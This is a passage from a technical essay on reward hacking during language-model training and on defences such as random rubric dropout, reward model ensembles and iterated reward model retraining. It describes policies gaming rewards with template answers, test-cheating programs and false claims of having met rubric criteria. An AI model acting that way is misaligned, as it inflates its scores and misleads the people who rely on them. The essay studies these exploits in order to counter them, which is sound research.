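In their simplest example, half of the applicants are qualified and have a score of 2, and the other half are unqualified and have a score of 1. Being accepted is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the university accepts everyone with a score of 2, all the unqualified applicants will raise their scores, and the university will be right about only half of the applicants. Accepting everyone or nobody is no better. If the university instead always accepts a score of 2 and accepts a score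 of 1 half of the time, raising the score increases the chance of acceptance by only 0.5. That gain is no greater than the cost, so nobody has a reason to raise their score. The university then accepts all the qualified applicants and rejects half of the others, so it is right 75 percent of the time.

A university can sometimes deal with gaming by raising the pass mark, but this makes some qualified applicants waste effort. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, scores run from 1 to 100, applicants with at least 50 are qualified, and each extra point takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance. A pass mark of 52 separates the two groups perfectly, because it isn't worthwhile for anyone below 50 to reach it. But qualified applicants with 50 or 51 have to gain one or two extra points. With one applicant at each score, their wasted effort adds up to the value of one acceptance.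 The university could instead accept an applicant with 49 with probability one-third, an applicant with 50 with probability two-thirds, and everyone above that. Nobody would then gain by raising a score, and the university would make an average of two-thirds of a mistake per 100 applicants. This is a better result if a mistake is as bad as wasting effort equal to the value of one acceptance.

Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of costs, some rule of this kind achieves the best balance between accuracy and the effort that qualified people waste. It works by making the chance of success rise gradually instead of suddenly.

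But the university must commit to the rule. Once nobody games the scores, it can improve its accuracy by rejecting everyone below 50, and applicants who expect this will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg suggest that using noisier information may be easier to sustain than a promise to make random decisions. A short random form of a test adds this noise to some extent, because the evaluator never learns the score on the whole pool of items.

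Truong and colleagues use this work to support hidden tests that give the same model different scores on different occasions. The comparison is reasonable if a small improvement can bring a large reward, such as first place on a leaderboard. If the reward rises steadily with the score, there is no jump for randomness to smooth out.

### Why sampling leaves the best policy unchanged

Many training rewards do rise steadily with the score, because they add up points over a set of items. Suppose that a pool has items with weights wₖ, and that sₖ(y) is 1 if response *y* meets item *k* and 0 otherwise. The reward on the full pool is

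R(y) = Σ wₖsₖ(y).

Now suppose that the grader scores each response on a random part of the pool. Let mₖ be 1 if the draw includes item *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and let every item have the same probability *p* of being included. If the draw doesn't depend on the response, the average reward over all possible draws is

E[Σ mₖwₖsₖ(y)] = Σ pwₖsₖ(y) = pR(y).

Sampling therefore multiplies the expected reward of every response by the same number. A policy's expected reward is an average over the responses it might give, so it changes by the same factor, and the policy that was best with the full pool is still best with sampling. *Rubric Dropout*, which removes a random share *f* of a rubric's criteria at each training step, gives the same result for the advantage, which is a response's reward minus the average reward of its group. Before any further scaling, the expected advantage is 1 − *f* times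 what it would be with the full rubric.

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. A careful answer meets six and an answer written to a template meets seven, with five in common. If the grader draws five criteria at random, the template scores higher in 50 percent of draws, the careful answer scores higher in 14 percent, and they tie in the rest. The template averages 3.5 points and the careful answer 3, so sampling halves the template's lead, but an optimizer still gains by using the template.

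The result holds only if the policy has no access to the drawn items before it responds and the draw does not depend on the response. With access, the policy could tailor its response to those items alone. Ederer and colleagues considered an employer who chooses the weights after seeing the employee's performance. This produces more balanced effort than choosing them by coin toss, because an employee who neglects one task makes the employer more likely to give that task the higher weight. Similarly, an evaluator could read a model's answers and then check the points where they seem weakest, which would change the expected reward and possibly the best policy.

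Drawing some items with higher probability than others has the same average effect as giving those items more weight. This can be useful, but a developer could get the same expected reward by changing the weights openly.

### What breaks the equivalence

Sampling can still change behavior if the optimizer maximizes something other than the average reward, if it never reaches the best policy, or if the designers use sampling to cover more of the domain. These exceptions apply to teachers, developers and policies in training to different degrees.

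| Exception | Teachers | Developers choosing what to optimize | Policy under gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass thresholds | Often | Sometimes | Only with all-or-nothing rewards |
| Risk aversion | Usually | Sometimes | No, with the usual objective |
| Limited time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy gradients | No | No | Yes |
| A larger pool | If designers add items | If designers add items | If designers add items |

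Suppose a pupil needs 60 percent to pass. On a test of all 100 topics, mastering 60 is enough. On a test of 20 randomly chosen topics, a pupil who has mastered 60 would pass only about 60 percent of the time, and would have to master about 73 to have a 95 percent chance. This may encourage a teacher to cover more topics. But a pupil who has mastered only 50, and would certainly fail the full test, has about a 23 percent chance of passing the short one. Sampling can therefore also reward pupils who prepare too little and hope for a lucky draw.

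A policy faces a threshold when, for example, a program earns a reward only if it passes every software test. Suppose there are 50 tests and the grader runs ten at random. A program that fails one of the 50 earns the reward in 80 percent of draws, and a program that fails five earns it in 31 percent. If the grader ran all 50, neither program would earn anything, so their rewards would not show which was closer to correct. Sampling makes the average reward higher for the program with fewer failures, but it also rewards faulty programs.

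A correct program still gets a higher reward on average, since it always passes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes such noisy rewards with Youden's index, the probability that a good response gets the reward minus the probability that a bad one does. The sign of the index determines whether good or bad responses have the higher expected reward after scaling within a group. With all 50 tests, the index for the correct program against the program with one failure is 1. With ten tests it is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the signal is weaker but still favors the correct program. A program that cheats to pass all 50 tests will also pass any ten of them, so sampling would not expose it.

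**Risk aversion.** Teachers with a salary or a job at stake have good reason to avoid a bad result, so uncertainty about the test may lead them to cover the syllabus more evenly. A developer may likewise want to avoid publicly failing a safety test. But if the top-ranked model gets nearly all the attention, a developer may prefer to take the risk of specializing and hope for a favorable draw. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, so a response that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability is worth the same as one that always earns 5. The insurance motive in Ederer and colleagues' model is therefore absent unless the developer penalizes variable rewards.

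**Limited time.** The equivalence concerns the best policy, which training may never reach. If sampling halves the expected reward and nothing corrects for this, updates are smaller on average and the policy learns more slowly. When training stops, the policy may have picked up fewer shortcuts, but it will also have made less real progress, much as if the developer had stopped earlier. Teachers and developers also have deadlines, and an unpredictable test gives them less time to benefit from any pattern they find.

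**Noisy gradients.** Random draws also make each update noisier, and they add more noise to some responses than to others. For a draw that keeps each criterion independently, *Rubric Dropout* gives the variance of a response's advantage, before scaling, as

f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²,

where δₖ is the difference between the response's result on criterion *k* and the group's average result. Suppose that two responses each beat the rest of the group by about 4 points on the full rubric. One does so on a single criterion worth 4 points, and the other on four criteria worth 1 point each. If the grader drops half of the criteria, both have an expected advantage of about 2. The standard deviation is about 2 for the response that relies on one criterion, but only about 1 for the other.

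A model may therefore learn a trick aimed at one criterion more slowly than a broad improvement. *Rubric Dropout* presents this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. It does not apply to a shortcut that satisfies many criteria, because the reward for that shortcut has as little noise as the reward for a broadly better answer. This can happen when several criteria repeat the same requirement. If a rubric states a requirement in three ways and the grader independently drops each with a probability of one half, all three disappear in only one draw in eight, and a shortcut that satisfies the requirement still earns some reward in the other seven.

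Reward scaling can also change which response training favors. *Rubric Dropout* divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a small lead can count as much as a large one. Suppose a group has only two responses, one that meets a single criterion worth 5 points and another that meets four criteria worth 1 point each. With the full rubric, the first response wins by 5 to 4. If the grader keeps each criterion with a probability of 0.4, the first response wins 40 percent of draws and the second wins 52 percent. With two responses, the winner always gets an advantage of 1 and the loser −1, so on average training now favors the second response. Only the ranking matters, not the margin, as with the percentile bonuses described earlier. In larger groups, the effect depends on the other responses.

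Sampling can change the best policy most directly by letting a developer test more of the domain with the same number of checks. If a developer can run only ten checks per response, a fixed rubric can have only ten criteria. With sampling, the developer could write 50 criteria and check a random ten each time. The expected reward would then depend on all 50, as in Lazear's secret test. The change comes from the 40 extra criteria, which help only if they measure something the first ten missed.

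*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) shows why coverage matters. In its model, an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goals, drives the system's behavior. If a quality has a true weight of *w* and the evaluation gives it a weight of *r*, the system acts as if its weight were λr + (1 − λ)w. If the evaluation doesn't cover the quality, that weight is only (1 − λ)w.

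Suppose two qualities each have a true weight of 1, the evaluation covers only one of them, with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.8. The effective weights are then 1 and 0.2. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the system puts 96 percent of its effort into the covered quality, although an even split would be best. Sampling from the evaluation's existing items would not change this allocation.

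Wang and Huang argue that coverage is especially hard to maintain for AI agents with many tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to evaluate and 20 create at least 210, so a pool five times as large could soon be too small. They assume that each quality takes separate effort to evaluate. Their argument would be weaker if one capable grader could judge many interactions at once.

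Sampling doesn't always save money for a larger pool. In *Rubric Dropout*, the grader checks the whole rubric in a single call, and the training code then leaves some of the results out of the reward. The method adds no criteria and doesn't reduce grading, so any benefit must come from the noise, the scaling or the limited number of training steps.

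## Scoring each training step on a random part of the rubric

Training against an imperfect reward usually improves a model at first and damages it later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured both phases in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took their gold scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters because human judgments would have cost too much to collect on this scale. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the larger model's preferences, and used each one as the proxy reward for a language model.

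As training continued, the proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Its course depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gain in gold score from reinforcement learning was close to

R = d(α − β log d),

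where α and β are constants for a given proxy. By this formula, the gain is back to zero when *d* is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Without a penalty on *d*, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a model that peaked at step 200 would lose everything it had gained by about step 540. That figure is only a rough guide, because it extends a fitted curve.

Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy reward were the gold score plus independent noise, and the two were normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy would be real, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but wouldn't fall. The decline therefore suggests systematic errors that training exploits, or at least noise that doesn't fit these assumptions. Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for moving away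 from its starting point, which had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

### One mask for each group of responses

*Rubric Dropout*, by a team from Scale AI and four universities, reports the same pattern for rubrics. In an ordinary run on medical prompts, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. The team attributes this to the rubric never changing. Many criteria, such as "well-organized," are general and recur across prompts. A policy can satisfy this one by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, which earns the reward at every step regardless of the content.

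With dropout, the training code removes a random fraction *f* of each rubric's criteria at every step, always keeping at least three. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that the response meets:

R̃ = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ.

As before, wₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, sₖ is 1 if the response meets it, and mₖ is 1 if the draw includes it. The values of mₖ make up the mask. Tests of the finished model always use the full rubric.

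The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the code turns their rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ:

Aᵢ = (R̃ᵢ − μ)/σ.

If a group of four responses has rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.07, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The update makes the last response more likely and the first less likely.

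All the responses to a prompt share one mask, because scoring them on different criteria would sometimes reward the worse response. Suppose a rubric has four equal criteria, and response A meets the first three while response B meets only the first two. If the code keeps two criteria at random and uses them for both responses, A wins when the third criterion is among them, which happens half of the time, and otherwise they tie. If each response had its own random pair, A would still win half of the time, but B would win about 8 percent of the time because its pair was easier.

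Barlevy and Neal's bonus scheme relies on the same principle, because pupils can be ranked fairly on a new test only if they all take it. Sharing the mask also gives the whole group the same reward denominator, which cancels when the code divides by σ. In school-testing terms, the method rotates the form between steps but does no matrix sampling within a group.

### How the noise might slow a shortcut

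The variance formula given earlier implies that dropout adds more noise to an advantage that comes from few criteria. Suppose that *f* is 0.5 and that two responses each have an advantage of 1 on the full rubric, before the division by σ. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 if the advantage comes from a single criterion, and 0.16 if it comes from ten equal ones. The policy may therefore learn a broad improvement faster than a trick aimed at one criterion.

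The team is right to treat this as only an intuition. The code draws a separate mask for each prompt, so the noise partly cancels when one shortcut works on many prompts. If a bulleted summary meets the same criterion on 64 prompts in one step, the noise in its average advantage falls from 0.5 to 0.06. Noise should therefore slow down the general templates that the team blames less than it slows down other shortcuts.

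The division by σ may matter more. Suppose a group has two responses that differ on one criterion. If the mask keeps that criterion, the better response gets an advantage of 1, however small the difference in reward, and if the mask removes it, the responses tie and both get 0. With *f* at 0.5, the better response's average advantage is 0.5. If it instead leads on ten criteria, the mask keeps at least one of them in 1,023 of 1,024 draws on average, so its average advantage is almost 1. Dropout therefore gives the narrow lead about half as much weight as the broad one, and averaging over prompts doesn't remove this difference.

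Narrow leads are probably common. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that all responses in a group got the same verdict on 52 to 81 percent of criteria, depending on the model and data. But a narrow lead can be deserved. Advice to call an ambulance may satisfy only one criterion among thirty, and dropout would weaken the incentive to include it as much as the incentive to use a trick.

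### Results at three model sizes

The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, whose rubrics averaged nearly 30 criteria. GPT-4o mini graded the responses during training. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions from other benchmarks, and Claude's grades served as the gold scores. The medical test had 1,000 questions with criteria written by physicians, and the science test had 368 questions that did not appear in training.

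The table shows the average gold score, in percent, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

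Eleven of the twelve dropout runs did better than the ordinary run of the same size, and the twelfth matched it. Peak scores were similar. For the largest model, the peak in medicine was 31.2 percent without dropout and 31.5 percent with 50 percent dropout. In science, the peaks were 67.5 and 69.8 percent. Dropout helped mostly after the peak, when scores fell less in the runs that used it.

In science, the largest model's gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it, so dropout prevented about a quarter of the fall. A developer who stopped the ordinary run at its peak would have a model that scores 67.5, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. But finding the peak requires a gold judge, and Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini. Dropout is most useful to developers who can't check the gold score often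 enough to know when to stop.

The grades for individual criteria are some evidence that the gains are real. At step 600, GPT-4o mini accepted a similar share of the largest model's science criteria with dropout (88.3 percent) as without it (89.5 percent), while Claude accepted 53.4 percent with dropout and 46.0 percent without. The gains were largest on criteria that required substance. With dropout, Claude's acceptance rate rose from 41.9 to 55.9 percent on science criteria that required a comparison, but only from 59.5 to 63.4 percent on those that required an example. Even with dropout, GPT-4o mini accepted more than a third of the science criteria while Claude rejected them.

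In medicine, the team also varied how much of the rubric the code removed. A criterion counts as over-credited in the table if GPT-4o mini accepted it and Claude did not.

| Share of criteria removed | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late gold score | 28.2 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 28.5 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| Over-credited criteria | 40.4% | 39.5% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 37.2% | 37.8% |

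At 60 percent dropout, the gold score was lower than without dropout. The team had expected this once the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. That is plausible, but an average medical rubric still has about 12 criteria left at this setting, compared with 15 at 50 percent. Three criteria seem unlikely to explain the whole difference, so part of the drop may be chance.

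### Variation between runs and judges

Nearly every figure comes from a single training run, but the team trained the medium-sized model in medicine twice with 50 percent dropout. One run had a late gold score of 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other had 23.1, slightly below the ordinary run's 23.2. The two dropout runs had the same settings but differed by 3.1 points, which is more than any gain in medicine. Two runs are too few to estimate the variation well, but they make the medical results look weak. The science results are stronger, since all six dropout runs did better than the ordinary runs and the two largest models gained up to 7 points.

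The gold judge is a language model. If it were always too strict or too lenient, the whole curve would move up or down, which, as the team rightly points out, can't make gold scores fall while the proxy rises. A judge whose errors change with the policy could produce that pattern. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that a lot may depend on the choice of judge, particularly in science. Two judges from different model families compared answers from a rubric-trained model with those of the untrained one, without seeing a rubric. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1 percent of pairs and the other in 90 percent. That study used different models and prompts, so its result doesn't overturn the gains from dropout, but a second gold judge would make those gains much more convincing.

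Length also complicates the science results. Late in the ordinary run, every response reached the maximum length, so some of the lost gold score may come from answers that were cut off. Wording stayed more varied in the dropout runs, which the team sees as a sign that the responses relied less on templates.

It is also unclear whether redrawing the mask matters. The 600 steps covered the training prompts only about 1.3 times, so most prompts had only one or two masks. During the first pass, dropout had the same effect as permanently deleting a random half of each rubric before training. Only the general criteria that recur across prompts were scored in some steps and dropped in others. The gold scores had peaked and begun to fall before this first pass ended at about step 460. A run with shortened but fixed rubrics would show how much of the benefit comes from rotation, but the team did not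 include one.

The team continued the largest model's runs for two full passes, and the gap persisted. At equal levels of over-crediting, the dropout run had a higher gold score at every point in medicine, by 0.2 to 2.5 points, and at nearly every point in science. This is evidence that dropout does more than delay the same decline, though it again comes from only one run per condition.

### Criteria that repeat each other

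Repeated requirements, which weaken dropout, are easy to find in real rubrics. One medical rubric in the study concerns the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires the response to state that the injury is most common between ages 2 and 3, and another requires the exact interval "2 to 3 years" in a separate sentence.

Block dropout removes such criteria together. Before training, a language model converts the text of each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The code links criteria whose lists are similar enough, treats each linked set as a block, and splits any block that is too large. During training, it keeps or drops whole blocks. The method needs no extra grading but depends on a similarity threshold that the team chose in advance and did not vary in training.

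Dropout can have much less effect than expected because criteria overlap. In a small check on eight science prompts, dropping half of the criteria removed only about 20 percent of the variation in reward among responses. The team estimated that dropping criteria in blocks would raise this to about 30 percent.

In the reported comparisons, block dropout raised gold scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points more than ordinary dropout did, and it reduced over-crediting in both subjects and at all three model sizes. The largest gain, in medicine with the medium-sized model, is doubtful. The team had two runs of each method and compared the later ones, which scored 25.9 with blocks and 23.1 without. In the earlier pair, block dropout scored lower, 25.1 against 26.2. Averaged over both pairs, its lead is less than a point. The idea makes sense and most of the evidence favors it, but the gains are small relative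 to the variation between runs.

Grouping also doesn't correct a badly chosen criterion. The same elbow rubric requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and at least two mentions each of two technical names. A policy can meet both requirements without giving parents better advice, and with dropout they still count toward the score whenever the mask keeps them.

### Reweighting criteria instead of dropping them

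A criterion doesn't help rank a group of responses if all of them meet it or none do. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, therefore proposed POW3R, which gives more weight during training to criteria on which the current responses differ. Suppose a rubric has two equally weighted criteria, and 8 of 16 responses meet the first but only 1 meets the second. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* tested, POW3R would multiply the first weight by about 1.17 and the second by about 0.83.

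Tyagi and colleagues found that POW3R beat ordinary rubric training in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. In *Rubric Dropout*, however, it had the lowest late gold score of the largest model's medical runs, 27.0, and the most over-crediting. Two researchers worked on both papers, so the test was unlikely to be biased against POW3R, but the version they used lacked its smoothing over time and its balancing of categories.

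The two findings are compatible because Tyagi and colleagues measured how well the model satisfied rubrics, while the gold score also depends on whether the training judge was right to give credit. Speed may also explain some of the difference. If POW3R progresses through training faster, a comparison at steps 400 to 600 measures it further into its decline. Its best gold score, 31.0, was almost the same as the ordinary run's. Yazdani and colleagues used validation prompts to pick each method's best checkpoint and found POW3R about 0.9 points ahead of ordinary training.

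### Tests by other researchers

Yazdani and colleagues also ran the closest thing to an independent test of dropout, though mainly to reduce the amount of grading. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four sets of rubrics, rewarding it on a random half of the criteria. On new prompts graded with the full rubrics, it scored 2.3 points lower than when it was trained on all the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* reported almost no such drop, but measured it only on the training prompts.

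This result suggests that dropout lowers scores for a developer who already stops training at the right time. It doesn't show whether dropout reduces reward hacking. The same judge graded both training and testing, so the final scores could include the same errors as the reward. Yazdani and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide a later decline.

Yazdani and colleagues used item response theory to pick the criteria that best distinguished the current responses, much as an adaptive test picks questions. Using half of the criteria and a reward based on the same theory, the model scored within 0.1 points of one trained with ordinary rewards and graded on every criterion. On the medical and science rubrics, this roughly halved the number of grading requests and shortened each training step by about a quarter. Random selection is less predictable, but it uses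 grading less efficiently.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* raises a different doubt because it traces the damage to adding up points. Dropout still adds up the points of the criteria it keeps, so easy criteria can still make up for a missing decision. The damage also came early in that paper's repeated medical runs, where the score on physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. The runs in *Rubric Dropout* separated only after their peaks, at around step 200. If both patterns occurred in the same model, dropout would help too late to prevent much of the harm.

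Some shortcuts should still work under almost any mask. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric, even when it had left out the derivation or explanation the prompt asked for. Its average score was 0.83, but this fell to 0.42 when a judge regraded the answers with instructions to disregard such claims and quote supporting text. A response can make these claims about every requirement, so it would do equally well on any random part of the rubric. By step 600, all eight responses had full marks in 41 percent of groups. The responses in these groups would tie under every possible mask, so dropout could not change what the model learned from them.

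Dropout can't add missing criteria either. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name, so the response gets full marks, as it would on any part of that rubric. The paper's method repairs the rubric before training. One AI agent writes flawed answers that still get full marks, another revises the criteria to catch them, and the two repeat this for several rounds. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Developers could also apply dropout to a repaired rubric, since it changes only how often each part counts.

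### Random test cases in genetic programming

Researchers in genetic programming used random subsets of tests well before anyone applied them to rubrics. Genetic programming starts with a population of simple programs, runs them on test cases, and combines or alters the better ones to produce the next generation. Running every program on every case takes up most of the computing time.

Many of these systems choose parents by lexicase selection, which *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes. The computer shuffles the test cases and keeps only the programs that do best on the first one. It then compares the survivors on the second case, and so on until one program is left or the cases run out. Suppose one program passes nine of ten cases and another passes only the tenth. Selection by total score would always choose the first program,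 but lexicase selection chooses the second whenever the shuffle puts the tenth case first, which happens a tenth of the time. A program with a rare strength can therefore survive despite a low total. Rubric rewards lack this protection because they add up the points.

Down-sampled lexicase selection draws a random subset of cases once per generation and uses it to choose all the parents. According to *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2023), Moore and Stanton proposed it in 2017 for costly robotics experiments, and it has since raised success rates on a variety of problems. The subset is the same for all candidates being compared and changes each round, like the shared mask in *Rubric Dropout*.

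Down-sampled lexicase selection seems to succeed because it allows a longer search. *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP* (2024) explains that using a tenth of the test cases allows ten times as many generations with the same amount of computation. *The Environmental Discontinuity Hypothesis for Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2022) reports that Helmuth and Spector found evidence in 2021 against the idea that constantly changing the test cases is useful in itself. *Rubric Dropout* saves no grading, so it can't benefit from a longer search in the same way. Research on genetic programming therefore gives little support to the idea that a changing target is enough to improve the result.

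Researchers in the two fields ran into the same practical problem. A random subset can leave out an important case for several generations while including several that test nearly the same thing. If each generation uses a tenth of the cases, a given case has a 35 percent chance of being left out ten times in a row, and a program that handles it well may disappear in the meantime. Informed down-sampling reduces this risk by running a sample of the programs on all the cases and recording which cases the same programs solve. *A Static Analysis of Informed Down-Samples* (2023) describes how the method uses this record to estimate how different the cases are before it chooses the subset. Block dropout instead measures similarity by the wording of the criteria, so it can fail to detect that two differently worded criteria reward the same behavior.

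## Changing reward models, graders and hidden tests during training

Dropping criteria at random leaves the grader and the wording of the rubric unchanged, so a response that exploits a weakness in either can keep its advantage. Developers can also change the scorer itself by using several reward models, retraining a reward model as the policy changes, rewriting the rubric, or replacing the software tests that check a program. Each method works against flaws that only some of the scorers have, but if they all have the same flaw, training rewards exploiting it at every step.

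### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same response, and their scores are combined into a single reward for training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine them: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average, which reduces a response's reward when the models disagree about it.

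Suppose an honest answer is worth 6 points and each of five reward models gives it 6. One trick produces an answer worth 4 points, but a flaw in the first model leads that model to give it 10. A second trick also produces an answer worth 4 points, but it exploits a flaw that all five models share, so each gives the answer 8.

| Reward | Honest answer | Trick that fools one model | Trick that fools all five |
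|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Average of five | 6 | 5.2 | 8 |
| Lowest of five | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Average minus half the variance | 6 | 2.3 | 8 |

All three rules score the honest answer above the trick that exploits one model, but none of them affects the shared flaw. The plain average is the least reliable. If the first model's score were 20 instead of 10, the average would be 7.2 and the trick would again beat the honest answer, while the lowest score would still be 4.

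Even using the lowest of the five models' scores gives incomplete protection, because training can try many tricks. Suppose each of 10,000 tricks has an independent 20 percent chance of fooling each model. About 2,000 would fool the first model, and about three would fool all five by coincidence. If another 100 tricks exploit a flaw that all five models share, those would fool all five too.

To test the rules, Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label the better of two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. They trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, changing only the random seed. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then used the five models as an ensemble, both to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses per prompt and to provide the reward in 3,000 steps of reinforcement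 learning.

Picking responses with the ensemble raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent over a single reward model, and by up to about 75 percent with the noisy labels. The gold score did not decline under the two cautious rules, but it did under the plain average with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which lowered performance.

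Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which produced 25 reward models for every task and size. On ordinary test data the 25 were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

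Ensembles with different pretraining worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than a single model. Some flaws remained in every case. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. These flaws probably remained because the reward models for each task learned from the same human-labeled data, so they could all learn the same misleading pattern. Coste and colleagues' labels came from another reward model, whose preferences may have been easier to imitate.

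Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a general version of this limit. They consider *n* reward models drawn independently from one distribution, such as repeated training runs, and a policy trained optimally on their average. As *n* grows, the policy's true performance approaches that of a policy trained optimally on the average of all possible models from the distribution, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large enough ensemble therefore gets rid of reward hacking if the average of all possible models is correct, but it converges on any bias in that average. Suppose each model's score has an independent error of 2 points and a shared error of 1 point. Averaging 16 models cuts the independent error to 0.5 points but leaves the shared error at 1 point.

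Ensembles also need more memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes. With five graders, a medical run like the one described earlier would need 768,000 gradings instead of 153,600. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the parameters of several reward models into one model, which scores each response once.

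Alternation also needs only one score per response. At each training step, the developer picks one of the five models at random and uses it to score all the responses to a prompt. As with random criteria, the expected reward is the same as with the average of all five. But if the training code rescales rewards within each group, alternation can be more robust than averaging. For example, if a group contains one honest answer and the trick that gets 20 points from the first model and 4 from the others, averaging always scores the trick higher, by 7.2 to 6. With alternation, the honest answer scores higher four times out of five, and rescaling removes the effect of the trick's large margin in the remaining case. The ensemble experiments combined the scores at every step, so they offer only indirect evidence about alternation.

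### Retraining the reward model

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on. As the policy changes, it produces new kinds of responses that the reward model was not trained on, and some of them get undeservedly high scores. Developers can collect preferences on the policy's latest responses and train a new reward model on those preferences.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this process. In each round, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters on these labels and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

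Retraining considerably reduced overoptimization, though some remained after the fourth round. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth, it stayed positive at similar distances in every version that restarted the policy from its original state. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

The best method was to train each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far. This seems to have helped mainly by providing more data. When Wolf and colleagues drew a sample from all the rounds that was no larger than one round's data, the result was only slightly better than with the newest data alone. The older data may also keep the reward model from forgetting flaws it had learned to recognize, but forgetting seems to have been a small problem over four rounds. It could be worse in a longer process.

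Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the newest model. Ensembles were more useful with larger reward models of 160 million parameters, and by the fourth round they performed almost as well as pooling all the data.

Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. A policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting discards most of the training, however, since four rounds take 24,000 steps and the final policy keeps only the last 6,000.

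The gold model in this experiment was right by definition, but human raters can be wrong. If they prefer confident answers to correct ones, each round of new preferences will train the same mistake into the new reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots. The simulation could not show how serious this problem is, because the gold model that supplied its preferences had no blind spots.

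### Rewriting the rubric

Developers who grade with a rubric can respond to a new exploit by adding a criterion against it. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) automated this in *DR Tulu* for an 8-billion-parameter model that searches for information and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model searches the web for each prompt and turns what it finds into initial criteria, which stay in use throughout training.

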